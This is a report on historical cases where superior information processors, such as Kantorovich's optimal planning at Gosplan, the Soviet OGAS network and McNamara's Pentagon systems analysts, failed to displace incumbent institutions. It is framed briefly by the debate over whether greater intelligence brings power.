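# Historical cases where superior information processors failed to displace existing institutions

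## What counts as a superior information processor, and what counts as failing

In each of the six cases in this report, there is evidence, of varying quality, that a newcomer was better at an important task than an existing government, hospital, company or market. The older institutions still kept most of their power. Soviet mathematicians had better ways of working out production plans. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts compared weapons programmes by cost and effect. Researchers wrote diagnostic programs that outscored doctors on test cases. A computer manufacturer ran part of its business on an expert system, a program that applies hand-written if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Quantitative hedge funds trade on statistical models. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, so that the price works as a forecast, and some organisations have tried these markets, or teams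 of trained forecasters, in-house.

If being better at processing information brings power, it is odd that better processors have so often stayed subordinate. One argument about advanced AI assumes that greater intelligence brings power and resources. Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that money, allies, social standing and visible trustworthiness help too. Grace's evidence is rough and concerns individual people: someone with an IQ of 130 earns perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than everyone else. But salary is a poor measure of control over an institution, and IQ is a poor measure of ability at a particular job. The history of institutions bears more directly on the question, though it offers far fewer data points.

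### The terms

An *information processor* is any person, organisation or machine that takes in data and produces predictions, diagnoses, plans or decisions. A taxi driver and the navigation app on the driver's phone are both examples.

*Superior* here means measurably better than the incumbent at a stated task, on a stated test. If a navigation app's predicted arrival times are off by an average of three minutes over a hundred trips, and a driver's guesses for the same trips are off by an average of seven, the app is superior at predicting arrival times. It may still be bad at finding the right hotel entrance, which the test doesn't measure. The definition also excludes being good at getting one's way, because otherwise whoever held power would be superior by definition and there would be no failures to explain.

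The *incumbent* is the institution or profession that already holds the decisions, money or legal authority in a field. In the example, it is the taxi firm, which has the licences and the customers. Sociologists use the word similarly. *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) describes incumbents as the actors with disproportionate influence in a field, whose rules tend to favour them. Challengers can usually describe another way of running the field, but they mostly go along with the existing order while they wait for an opening. Even trade associations and accrediting bodies, which seem neutral, tend to protect the incumbents.

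Fligstein and McAdam offer a general sketch with one extended example, the US civil rights movement, so their work is more useful for its terms than as evidence. If the rules favour incumbents, however, that may include the rules about which test decides what is "superior". For example, a taxi firm that judges its drivers by passenger ratings can disregard a comparison of three minutes against seven.

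A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a choice that others must carry out. The taxi firm's dispatcher has one because drivers must take the fares she assigns them. The term comes from economics, where *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines it as "the right to decide on and to take an action". By power, Jensen and Meckling mean that a party's decision will take effect, and in modern societies the police powers of the state ultimately back it. Decision rights can also be divided. A machine operator may have the right to run and maintain a machine but not to sell it and keep the money. The definition does not depend on how much anyone knows about the machine.

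*Complementary resources* are whatever else it takes to turn a good answer into a result. For the taxi, that means a car, fuel, insurance and a licence to carry passengers. The idea widens what the economist David Teece calls complementary assets. His *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* argues that know-how almost never makes money without manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. Some of these assets are generic, like the factory equipment for making running shoes, which needs little adapting beyond the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised. When Mazda introduced the rotary engine, it needed repair shops that could work on it. A newcomer can usually hire generic resources, but if a resource is specialised and the incumbent controls it, the newcomer has to bargain with the institution it might replace.

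### How a better answer reaches a decision

Jensen and Meckling point out that when one person has useful knowledge and another has the right to decide, either the knowledge can be transferred to the person with the right, or the right can be transferred to the person with the knowledge.

Which of these happens depends partly on how much money and effort it takes to transfer the knowledge. They call knowledge "general" when it takes little, as with prices and quantities, and "specific" when it takes a lot, as with the quirks of one machine or the location of a half-empty freighter. The effort includes understanding, since someone who buys a physics book still has to learn the physics. In a market, when the knowledge is harder to transfer than the decision right, the people who have the knowledge will value the right more than its current owners do and will buy it from them.

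Inside an organisation, that route is mostly unavailable. An employee with a better production plan cannot buy the planning director's authority, because the director has no right to sell it. Someone higher up has to reassign it. Important decision rights are not for sale in planning ministries, defence departments or hospitals, so the market mechanism that would move authority to the people with the knowledge is missing or weak. Jensen and Meckling do not say so, but their argument also implies that a newcomer who packages its output well makes itself easier to do without. A forecast that fits into a single number is about as general as knowledge gets, so the incumbent can use the number without giving up the decision.

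What if the newcomer stays inside the organisation and gives advice? Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, for instance, but limited control over what it does. The model behind the distinction has a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects that look identical until someone investigates. With probability *E* the boss finds out which project suits her best, and with probability *e* the subordinate finds out which one suits him. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make that better than a blind choice or none. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate's knowledge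 therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

In a hypothetical example where the subordinate has a 90% chance of being informed (*e* = 0.9) and the boss has a 50% chance, the subordinate's knowledge decides 45% of cases. Raising *e* to 1 increases that share only to 50%, but keeping *e* at 0.9 and halving the boss's chance to 25% increases it to 67.5%. Beyond a certain point, then, the subordinate's influence depends much more on how little the boss knows than on how much the subordinate knows.

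The calculation holds both probabilities fixed, but in the full model each side chooses how hard to look for information. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, and if their aims differ enough, he may also tell her less. He has more influence when she has too many decisions and too little time, because she then approves what he proposes. These results are theoretical, and the assumption that an informed boss knows everything overstates what bosses know. Still, they offer one reason why a processor that does better on a test might gain little influence, even when nobody is being stupid or obstructive.

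### Three outcomes

A newcomer with a measurable advantage can end up in one of three positions.

*Displacement* means the newcomer takes over the incumbent's decisions, revenue or authority. For example, the maker of a navigation app displaces a cab firm if it starts its own cab service and takes the firm's customers.

In *absorption*, the incumbent hires, buys or copies the newcomer or its method and keeps its position. For example, a taxi firm installs the newcomer's app in all its cars and stays in business, probably with better arrival times.

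In *neutralisation*, the incumbent ignores, defunds, restricts or closes the newcomer. For example, the firm bans phones from the dashboard or never looks at the results of the hundred trips.

In Jensen and Meckling's terms, displacement gives the decision right to whoever has the knowledge, absorption gives the knowledge to whoever has the decision right, and neutralisation moves neither. An incumbent may absorb a newcomer for ten years and then close it, or copy one part of a method and suppress the rest, so some cases need two labels at different dates.

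Failure here means failing to displace the existing institution, so absorption counts as failure, as does neutralisation. A company that sells software to hospitals never wanted to run one and is probably delighted when they absorb it, but this still counts as failure because the hospitals keep power over the field. Only a change in formal authority, or in who collects the revenue, counts as displacement. The harder borderline case is an adviser whose proposals always go through, who has real authority but not formal authority. This does not count as displacement, because the boss can take back real authority whenever she decides to review the proposals herself. This strict rule makes failure look more common than a looser one would.

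### The method and the organisation that brought it

Whether the CAT scanner counts as a failure depends on whether one follows the technology or the company that introduced it. In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, scanned a pig's brain. The work led to the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body and which Teece ranks as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth. The technology itself succeeded, and later entrants took over the market and continued to make money from scanners.

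Teece explains such cases by a combination of how easily others can copy the know-how and who owns the complementary assets once the design has settled. Know-how ranges from the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which its owner can keep secret, to the simplex algorithm, a procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which is almost impossible to protect. A diagnostic rule or forecasting formula published in a journal is like the simplex algorithm, because anybody can use it, including the incumbent. A hedge fund's trading model is closer to the syrup formula, as long as the staff don't disclose it.

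Scholars of protest movements faced the same problem and handled it similarly. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes William Gamson's study of 53 American groups that challenged the political order between 1800 and 1945. Gamson judged each group by whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. A group that achieved both had a "full response", and one that achieved neither had "collapsed". Acceptance without gains was "co-optation", and gains without acceptance was "preemption". EMI's fate looks much like preemption, with other manufacturers in place of the political establishment.

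When the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 protest groups, he found, according to Giugni, that the timing of their success had nothing to do with how they organised or what tactics they used. National crises seemed to matter more. The dispute that followed was largely about statistical method. Similarly, if an incumbent adopts something like a new information processor's method twenty years later, the newcomer may have had little to do with it.

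### Four questions, and how the cases qualify

Histories of clever outsiders make good stories, and each one tends to bring its own moral. A standard remedy is to ask every case the same things. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, describe a procedure in which the researcher writes a set of general questions that reflect the aim of the study and puts all of them to each case. It grew out of research on foreign policy problems such as deterrence, partly to discourage decision-makers from leaning on a single historical analogy. For superior information processors, four questions do most of the work:

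1. How did anyone measure the newcomer's superiority, and how big was the margin?
2. Who held the decision?
3. What did the incumbent do?
4. What happened to the method afterwards?

The first question needs the most care. Outperforming the average practitioner differs from outperforming the best one, and an advantage on selected test cases may shrink in daily use. It also matters whether the newcomer's own developers ran the test. The second question covers real as well as formal authority, because whoever is officially in charge may not make the decisions. The third determines which outcome a case is assigned, and the fourth separates what happened to the method from what happened to the organisation.

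A case qualifies if it has a documented advantage, an identifiable incumbent, and a known outcome. George and Bennett warn against choosing cases because they are interesting or because plenty of data exist, and requiring a documented advantage partly runs into this problem. It favours fields that record performance, such as medicine and finance, over fields like diplomacy, where a superior judge of events might leave no record. Even a carefully chosen list of failures cannot show how common failure is.

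## Mathematical planners in the Soviet Union

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, decided what most of Soviet industry would produce each year and who would get it. Prices did little to steer production, because factories worked to output targets and received their materials by allocation. From the late 1930s a few mathematicians offered Gosplan a better method for drawing up its plans. Their leading figure, Leonid Kantorovich, shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics for it. By then Soviet factories and transport planners were using the method for particular jobs, but Gosplan never based the national plan on it.

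### Balancing by hand

Gosplan's staff worked with "material balances", which were two-sided tables for each important product. The table for steel listed where the steel would come from (production, imports and stocks) on one side and where it would go (factories, building sites, the army and exports) on the other. If the two sides did not match, the planners changed the plan until they did.

Suppose the planned uses of steel exceed the sources by 5 million tonnes. The planners can raise the steel mills' target, but each extra tonne of steel takes, say, 0.6 tonnes of coal, so the coal balance is now 3 million tonnes short. Mining more coal takes machinery made of steel, perhaps 0.05 tonnes for each tonne of coal, which leaves the steel balance short by another 150,000 tonnes. With only two products, the gaps shrink quickly and a clerk could close them in a morning. But steel mills also need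 ore, electricity and railway wagons, which have their own balances. With thousands of products, nobody could work through every correction by hand. The planners usually stopped early and cut allocations to low-priority uses, often consumer goods, or told factories to manage with less material.

Even if every balance had come out perfectly, the planners would have known only that their plan was consistent, not whether another plan could produce more from the same mines and machines.

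### The plywood problem

Kantorovich was a 25-year-old mathematics professor in Leningrad when engineers from the Plywood Trust brought him a small version of that question in 1937. The trust had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood, and each machine peeled some woods faster than others. The trust needed to divide the machines' time so that they produced as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions (Gardner 1990, *L. V. Kantorovich*).

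Gardner reduces the problem to two machines and two woods, with equal amounts of each wood wanted. If a machine spends all its time on one wood, it peels this many units:

| | Wood 1 | Wood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 2 | 20 | 40 |

A foreman might have each machine peel equal amounts of both woods. Machine 1 would produce 5 of each. Machine 2 would spend two-thirds of its time on wood 1 and one-third on wood 2, and produce 13⅓ of each. Together they would produce 18⅓ of each.

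He can produce 9% more of each wood with the same machines if machine 1 peels only wood 1. Machine 2 can peel two units of wood 2 in the time it takes to peel one of wood 1, whereas machine 1 peels both woods at the same rate. Machine 1 then produces 10 units of wood 1. Machine 2 divides its time equally between the woods and produces 10 units of wood 1 and 20 of wood 2, which brings the total to 20 units of each.

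With two machines one can spot this by looking. With eight machines and five woods one can't, and Kantorovich's method was to search for prices instead. Give each wood a price, let every machine peel whatever earns the most, and adjust the prices until the total comes out in the right proportions. Keep the price of wood 2 at 1 and try three prices for wood 1:

- At a price of 1, machine 2 earns 20 from wood 1 and 40 from wood 2, so it peels only wood 2. Machine 1 earns the same either way. The nearest the factory can get to equal amounts is 10 of wood 1 and 40 of wood 2.
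- At a price of 3, both machines earn more from wood 1, and the factory produces 30 of wood 1 and no wood 2 at all.
- At a price of 2, machine 1 earns 20 from wood 1 and 10 from wood 2, so it peels wood 1. Machine 2 earns 40 whichever it peels, so it can take on any mixture, including the half-and-half one that brings the total to 20 of each.

Kantorovich started from the most the factory could make of each wood, 30 units of wood 1 or 50 of wood 2, and set the prices in the opposite ratio, at 5 for wood 1 and 3 for wood 2. At these prices machine 1 peels wood 1, but machine 2 peels wood 2 because it would earn 120 from wood 2 and 100 from wood 1. This leaves the factory with too little wood 1. He then raised the price of wood 1 just enough to make another machine switch. At a price of 6, machine 2 earns 120 from either wood. Prices of 6 and 3 have the required ratio of 2, so the search ends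 after one adjustment.

According to Gardner, the trust's real problem takes seven rounds to solve. With many goods, it isn't always clear which price to change, and the procedure might loop without finishing. The American mathematician George Dantzig later supplied the simplex algorithm, which always finishes.

At the plywood factory, the best plan yields just under 5% more peeled wood than having every machine peel all five woods in the required proportions. Calculated from the speeds Gardner reprints for the eight machines, the totals are 78.7 units and about 75.1. The gain was modest, and a good foreman would have found some of it unaided.

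### Why the best plan comes with prices

The prices also prove that nobody can improve on the plan. At prices of 2 and 1, machine 1's output is worth at most 20 and machine 2's at most 40, so the factory's total output is worth at most 60. No schedule can produce 21 units of each wood, because they would be worth 63.

In January 1939 Kantorovich found a general proof that such prices exist. It can be shown on a graph with wood 1 on one axis and wood 2 on the other. One area contains every combination the machines can produce, and a second contains every combination that would be better than the best plan. The two areas cannot overlap, because the machines could then produce something better than the best plan. If both areas are convex, meaning that their edges have no dents, a straight line fits between them, and its slope is the ratio of the prices. In the example, the line falls by two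 units of wood 2 for each unit of wood 1. If a plan is not the best, the machines can produce some of the combinations that are better than it, so the areas overlap and no line can separate them.

Anyone who has found the best plan has therefore also found a set of prices, even if the problem didn't involve money. There may be more than one set. If the trust had wanted four units of wood 2 for each unit of wood 1, the best plan would have been 10 units of wood 1 and 40 of wood 2, and any price ratio between 1 and 2 would have supported it. Conversely, if managers maximise the value of their output at the wrong prices, they produce the wrong things, like the factory above with 30 units of one wood and none of the other.

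Gardner points out that the argument extends to a whole economy, provided that the set of output combinations the country can produce is also convex and that someone has fixed the proportions in which it wants the goods. Kantorovich worked out prices for land, water and forests, which planners had been treating as free, and a figure that behaved like a rate of interest. Official doctrine held that value comes from labour, so a price for land or a return on capital sounded like capitalism. Before publishing his main book, he renamed his prices from "resolving multipliers" to "objectively determined valuations", partly to distinguish them from the values in Marx's theory.

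### What Gosplan did with the idea

Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan to suggest reforming the prices it used in planning. Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. Gardner thinks Kantorovich was lucky, since other people who wrote critical letters in those years went to prison. In 1943 he gave up economics because it had become dangerous, and he was depressed about it for a long time. The book he had largely finished by then came out in 1959.

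Even a local success could get Kantorovich into trouble. The Egorov railway carriage plant in Leningrad produced enormous amounts of scrap when it cut parts from sheet metal. Adopting his method halved the scrap, but steel mills in the region had relied on that scrap and now ran short. The Leningrad party headquarters summoned Kantorovich to answer an accusation of sabotaging the economy. The military intervened and got him cleared because it needed him for the atomic bomb programme. Gardner takes the story from an article that a fellow economist published in the late 1970s, so it is a colleague's anecdote and may be exaggerated.

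If the account is roughly true, it shows why a better answer for one factory was not automatically better for other factories. A tonne of sheet metal used in a railway carriage is surely worth more than a tonne returned to the furnace. But the mills' output targets presumably assumed the usual deliveries of scrap, and nobody had changed the targets. A scrap price that rose with scarcity would have given the mills a reason to use other metal, but Gosplan had said it didn't need that reform.

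After Stalin died in 1953, Kantorovich's supporters tried again. In 1954 the vice-rector of Leningrad University wrote to the Soviet premier that optimal planning would raise national output by 50 to 70%. The documented gains, a few per cent more peeled wood and a halving of scrap at one plant, were far smaller. Gosplan's economists replied that the method's prices contradicted Marx and that the calculations would need far more information and computing power than the country had. But they were happy for local and industrial planners to use the method for transport and for cutting materials.

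Over the next decade the mathematicians gained institutions and official recognition, but not control of the national plan. Kantorovich got a laboratory in Siberia and, in 1965, a share of the Lenin Prize. The Academy of Sciences set up a Central Economic Mathematical Institute. Katsenelinboigen, the colleague behind the Egorov story, estimates in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986) that the field trained about 100 holders of the senior doctorate and 1,000 of the junior one, around 5% of all Soviet economists with those degrees. Under pressure from above, even Gosplan opened a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, but about ten years later it made the department a subdivision of another one. The planning journal *Planovoe Khoziaistvo* published ten articles on mathematical methods in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979, and then dropped the heading.

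Katsenelinboigen did not consider ideology the main obstacle, because Soviet leaders could find a quotation from Marx or Lenin to justify almost anything. Many of them liked mathematical planning because computers seemed to offer a more productive economy without disturbing the hierarchy. Market reform was much more threatening, since workers who had to answer for their own results would want to choose their own managers, and party officials would then lose their power to hand out jobs. But when researchers built working models, the planning system rejected them like "a foreign body". Growth kept slowing, and the politicians who had supported the mathematicians became disillusioned. Katsenelinboigen spent fifteen years in the field and had every reason to exaggerate its influence, so the admission that it had little effect on the economy is more believable.

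Statistical forecasters had more practical influence on long-range planning than the optimisers did, though their results were unwelcome. Their models correctly indicated that the country could not keep growing just by adding workers and machines, and that output per person would not overtake America's by the 1990s. They concluded that the country needed major social and political reform, which its leaders were unwilling to undertake.

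Under the definitions used here, Gosplan absorbed the method where the method could improve an existing plan, as in cutting metal or routing freight. It neutralised the part that would have changed how the plan and its prices were made.

### The national computer network

By the late 1950s some engineers had the more ambitious aim of connecting the whole economy by computer. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had found *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in machines and animals, in a secret military library. Soviet newspapers were then denouncing cybernetics as a capitalist pseudoscience, but Kitov could see that it was not. According to *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012), in the autumn of 1959 he apparently became the first person anywhere to propose a nationwide computer network for civilians. It would have linked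 computers at large factories and government agencies. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never supported it, as *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) recounts.

In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a larger version, which became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "All-State Automated System". P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes three tiers linked by the existing telephone lines: a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at important sites such as factories. Any terminal could contact any other without going through Moscow. Glushkov also wanted the system to handle electronic payments and eventually to do away with money. He argued that if planning stayed on paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

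Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of five. P2P Foundation gives 100 billion roubles and says that Glushkov promised a fivefold return, while others give 20 billion. Since 100 billion is five times 20 billion, the smaller figure was probably the expected cost and the larger one the expected benefit, and somebody later mixed them up. Either way the cost was very large, and Glushkov himself estimated the benefit.

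On 1 October 1970, Glushkov asked the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, at the Kremlin to fund OGAS, his planned national network. The United States had switched on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier, and CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* presents OGAS as a response to it. The two men whose support mattered most, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the premier Alexei Kosygin, were absent. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Yee 2017), a review of a history of the project, reports that the Politburo neither fully rejected OGAS nor approved it. In practice this was a refusal, because Glushkov did not get his network.

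The government bought many computers in the 1970s but left the management structure and the balance of power unchanged, according to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). The industrial ministries, which ran their industries like separate fiefdoms, did not want to share information or decision-making. Each built its own system, incompatible with the others. Ministers had reason to prefer this, because on Glushkov's network officials elsewhere could have seen a factory's figures before the ministry could adjust them.

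Gerovitch reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, after the campaign to computerise. The later figure amounts to about eight documents a day for every citizen. That is hard to believe if a person read each one, so the count may include a lot of machine printout. Still, nobody seems to have thought the paperwork was shrinking. A factory manager had to collect more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

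Individual industries did benefit from linear programming, the family of methods that includes Kantorovich's, according to the Times Higher Education review *How Not to Network a Nation*. The ministries adopted computers and optimisation because they could use both without giving up any authority. Connecting the computers would have reduced their authority, and they did not do it.

### The forecast from Washington

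American officials had expected a very different outcome. The Soviet Communist Party's 1961 programme called cybernetics crucial to building communism, and in October of that year, according to Gerovitch, a group of Soviet scientists published plans for a countrywide network of computer centres. The CIA became alarmed. In an October 1962 memo, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy, predicted that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole groups of Soviet industries. The administration set up a panel of experts to investigate.

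In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. The self-teaching factories did not exist, and Glushkov would not meet with the Politburo for another nine months.

Schlesinger had reasonable evidence that Soviet scientists were talented and that the party was enthusiastic. He inferred that the country would build the system and that it would make the country more powerful. He doesn't seem to have asked who would have to give up authority for that to happen. Gerovitch suggests that Schlesinger did not appreciate how much Soviet officials were using cybernetics to protect their hierarchies. By the early 1970s, Peters writes, cybernetics, which reformers had championed, had become part of the ordinary language of state control.

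Schlesinger was wrong that the Soviet Union would build OGAS, but it is impossible to tell whether he was also wrong about the advantage it would bring, because no working system was ever built.

### A factory or a whole economy?

There is decent evidence that the mathematicians were superior at planning for single factories and for transport, but none for the Soviet economy as a whole, because no one ever tried their methods on that scale. There are also good reasons to think that planning the whole economy would have been much harder than scaling up the plywood problem.

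One of them is the sheer amount of arithmetic. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, takes the best general methods for linear programming then available and looks at how many steps they need in the worst case. The number grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints and *ε* is the error one is willing to accept. If *n* and *m* grow together, this is roughly *n* to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

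In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products, counting each type of ball-bearing separately. In 2012 good software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and because computing time grows much faster than the number of variables, one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to the factories, as some of Kantorovich's followers hoped to do, is no quicker by any known method.

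The thousand-year figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and real problems are often easier. Since 2019 theorists have known of methods with an exponent of about 2.4, which would cut the same calculation to months, but nobody has made them practical for problems near this size. None of this was available in 1970, and Soviet computers were far slower.

Shalizi points out that accepting an approximate plan barely helps, because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm. Relaxing the accuracy from one part in a million to one part in a hundred reduces the thousand years to about 330. His follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), considers settling for the first plan that is good enough. This is probably no easier, because anyone who could do it quickly could keep raising the standard until they reached the best plan.

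Another possible shortcut is to plan each part of the economy separately. That saves much time, but the planning offices then have to coordinate with one another, and each starts to look like a firm in a market. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott claimed that a computer could work out a national plan quickly. Shalizi answers that Cockshott's method only adds up the resources required once someone has decided what to make and how to make it, which were the choices the plywood engineers had brought to Kantorovich.

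These answers are strong against anyone who promises the best possible plan for everything, but the mathematicians only needed a better plan than Gosplan's staff produced by hand. Those staff worked with a few thousand broad categories, not 12 million products, and a computer could have optimised over the same categories. Shalizi would object that such broad categories distort the result, and Kantorovich made that complaint about another economist's tables, but the hand-drawn balances had the same fault. Shalizi accepts that this kind of planning works when the data are good, the goal is clear and the problem is small enough, and that more computing power allows larger problems to be solved. A rough but useful improvement on Gosplan's work may therefore have been possible, at least by the 1970s.

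Inaccurate data were the worse problem, because a faster computer could not correct them. Factories had reasons to understate what they could do, since a low estimate brought an easy target. In the plywood example, suppose the manager of machine 2 reports half its true speed (10 units of wood 1 or 20 of wood 2). The best plan based on those figures gives 13⅓ of each wood, a third less than the factory could make. A foreman who knows the true speeds gets 18⅓ of each, even with the crude method.

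Katsenelinboigen says that supporters of optimal planning had assumed that factories would send up complete and accurate information. In the 1970s a group under the control scientist Alexander Lerner tried to design incentives for honest reporting. Then Lerner applied to emigrate to Israel and lost his job, and the work went little further. Soviet ministries resembled Aghion and Tirole's model, in which subordinates tell the boss less when their aims differ from hers.

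Gosplan's hand-calculated balances used the same false reports, so bad data gave them no obvious advantage over mathematical planning. But an official who had dealt with a factory for ten years might have learned to add a bit to the capacity it reported. A program would have used the reported figure unless someone had written in a correction.

The plywood problem was easier than the national one in two other ways. First, its graph had no dents. Real industries have fixed costs, such as the crew and minimum fuel that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs however few passengers it carries. These costs put dents in the set of things an economy can produce, and then the guarantee of prices fails and no general method finds the best plan quickly. Second, the Plywood Trust told Kantorovich what proportions of wood it wanted. In a national plan, somebody would have had to set the proportions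 for every product, choosing, for example, between more housing and more tanks. Shalizi argues that this is a question of values, which neither a dictator nor a vote could settle for millions of goods. Kantorovich's mathematical skill would not have helped him choose the mix.

The mathematicians' methods look superior for planning a factory or a transport network, possibly superior for a coarse national plan, and unproven beyond that. Gosplan's economists were defending their own jobs when they said the calculation was too big, but in 1954 they were right. So in some cases where the bureaucracy seems to have suppressed a better method, it was declining one that could not yet do what its supporters promised. The size of the calculation does not excuse Gosplan's resistance to price reform, because it could have charged for land, water or scrap without solving 12 billion equations. Planners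 eventually accepted the charges for natural resources, which Kantorovich counted among his greatest successes.

Chile tried something similar on a smaller scale under the socialist president Salvador Allende. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer helped design Project Cybersyn, which was meant to help the government plan the economy through a national telex network. New East Digital Archive notes that surviving photographs of its futuristic operations room have helped keep the project famous. General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended both the government and the project in September 1973, before anyone could judge whether it worked. Admirers treat Cybersyn as a lost alternative to the market, but Shalizi declined to offer an opinion on what it might have achieved.

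## Systems analysts in the Pentagon and the US budget

Unlike the Soviet mathematicians, the American economists who joined the Defense Department in 1961 worked directly for its head, Robert McNamara, who had just left the presidency of Ford to become Secretary of Defense. He recruited them from RAND, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, became comptroller and took over the department's budget. Alain Enthoven, who was 30, led a small group under Hitch called Systems Analysis, which became a separate office in 1965.

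Together they introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system, or PPBS. It changed which weapons the United States bought but had very little effect on how the country fought in Vietnam, where the analysts had their best evidence that they understood something the generals did not.

### Budgeting by purpose

Before 1961 the Army, Navy and Air Force each planned their own forces within a fixed share of the defense budget. Each service's budget listed spending by type, such as pay, fuel and construction. Nobody could look up what the country was paying for the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because the Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines were in different budgets. The Army also expected to be flown to a long war, while the Air Force was preparing for a short nuclear war and bought few transport planes.

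Enthoven and a RAND colleague had set out their thinking on these problems for professional economists in *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961). The system that followed had three stages. In planning, officials decided what the forces were for and compared ways to achieve those purposes. In programming, they grouped forces by purpose, regardless of service, and listed their costs for the next five years. Bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines were now in one group and competed with one another. In budgeting, officials turned the first year of the programme into a request to Congress. The five-year view mattered because a new weapon often costs little in its first year, and by the time the large bills arrive, it already has a factory and the support of several senators.

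### A bomber against a missile

The comparisons themselves were mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose the aim is to be able to destroy targets after a surprise attack, and the choice is between a bomber and a missile in an underground silo. The figures here are invented:

| | Bomber | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $40 million | $10 million |
| Weapons carried | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of surviving the attack | 25% | 80% |
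| Chance of then reaching the target area | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that each weapon destroys its target | 80% | 50% |
| Expected targets destroyed | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cost per target destroyed | $100 million | $33 million |

The missile does the same job as the bomber for a third of the money. The bomber is more accurate, but most bombers never leave the ground. An ordinary budget would show no difference between the two, because both cost $10 million per weapon.

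An analyst would then vary the assumptions. If radar gave enough warning for 75% of the bombers to take off, each bomber would destroy 1.2 targets on average, at $33 million per target, and the two options would tie. The choice depends mostly on how much warning there will be. An Air Force general and an economist can argue about that more usefully than about whether the country needs a new bomber.

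The second kind of calculation asked when to stop buying. In early 1968 McNamara gave Congress estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union:

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Using 400 warheads instead of 100 would have destroyed another 17% of Soviet industry, and using 1,600 instead of 400 would have destroyed another 1%. Beyond about 400, more warheads added little deterrence. McNamara himself had to decide how much destruction was enough to deter someone, because that couldn't be calculated.

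### What the analysts won

McNamara stopped the B-70, a supersonic bomber the Air Force badly wanted, after two prototypes. Congress voted extra money for it, but he declined to spend it. In December 1962 he cancelled Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, which dismayed the British government because it had planned its own nuclear force around the missile. He also limited the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, when some Air Force commanders wanted several times as many. Even that number was partly political. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House staff thought far fewer would do, and McNamara replied that he couldn't ask Congress for fewer than about 950.

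The analysts also corrected an overestimate of Soviet ground strength. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) describes how NATO planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 army divisions and concluded that it could not be stopped without nuclear weapons. The Soviet army had about 2 million men, or some 11,400 per division. The US Army had about a million men and 16 divisions, or more than 60,000 per division, counting support troops. These figures implied that most Soviet divisions were much smaller than American ones or well under strength, which was true.

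Nobody could test whether the analysts' judgement of weapons was superior, because there was no nuclear war to check it against. Enthoven reportedly told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. This was fair, but it meant that the analysts had no experience of nuclear war to support their judgement either. McNamara's preference for efficiency also produced the TFX, a single fighter for the Air Force and the Navy. The Navy's version was too heavy for its carriers, and its programme ended in 1968. Under this report's definition, the analysts had a plausible advantage in choosing weapons, but a measured one only on narrower questions like the size of a Soviet division.

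The analysts also had no authority of their own. Their influence came mainly from writing the first drafts of McNamara's memos to the president on each type of force. The services could then only comment on those drafts. The analysts' youth and occasional lack of tact made them enemies, according to American Heritage, but this was tolerable as long as McNamara stayed.

### The enemy's rate of losses

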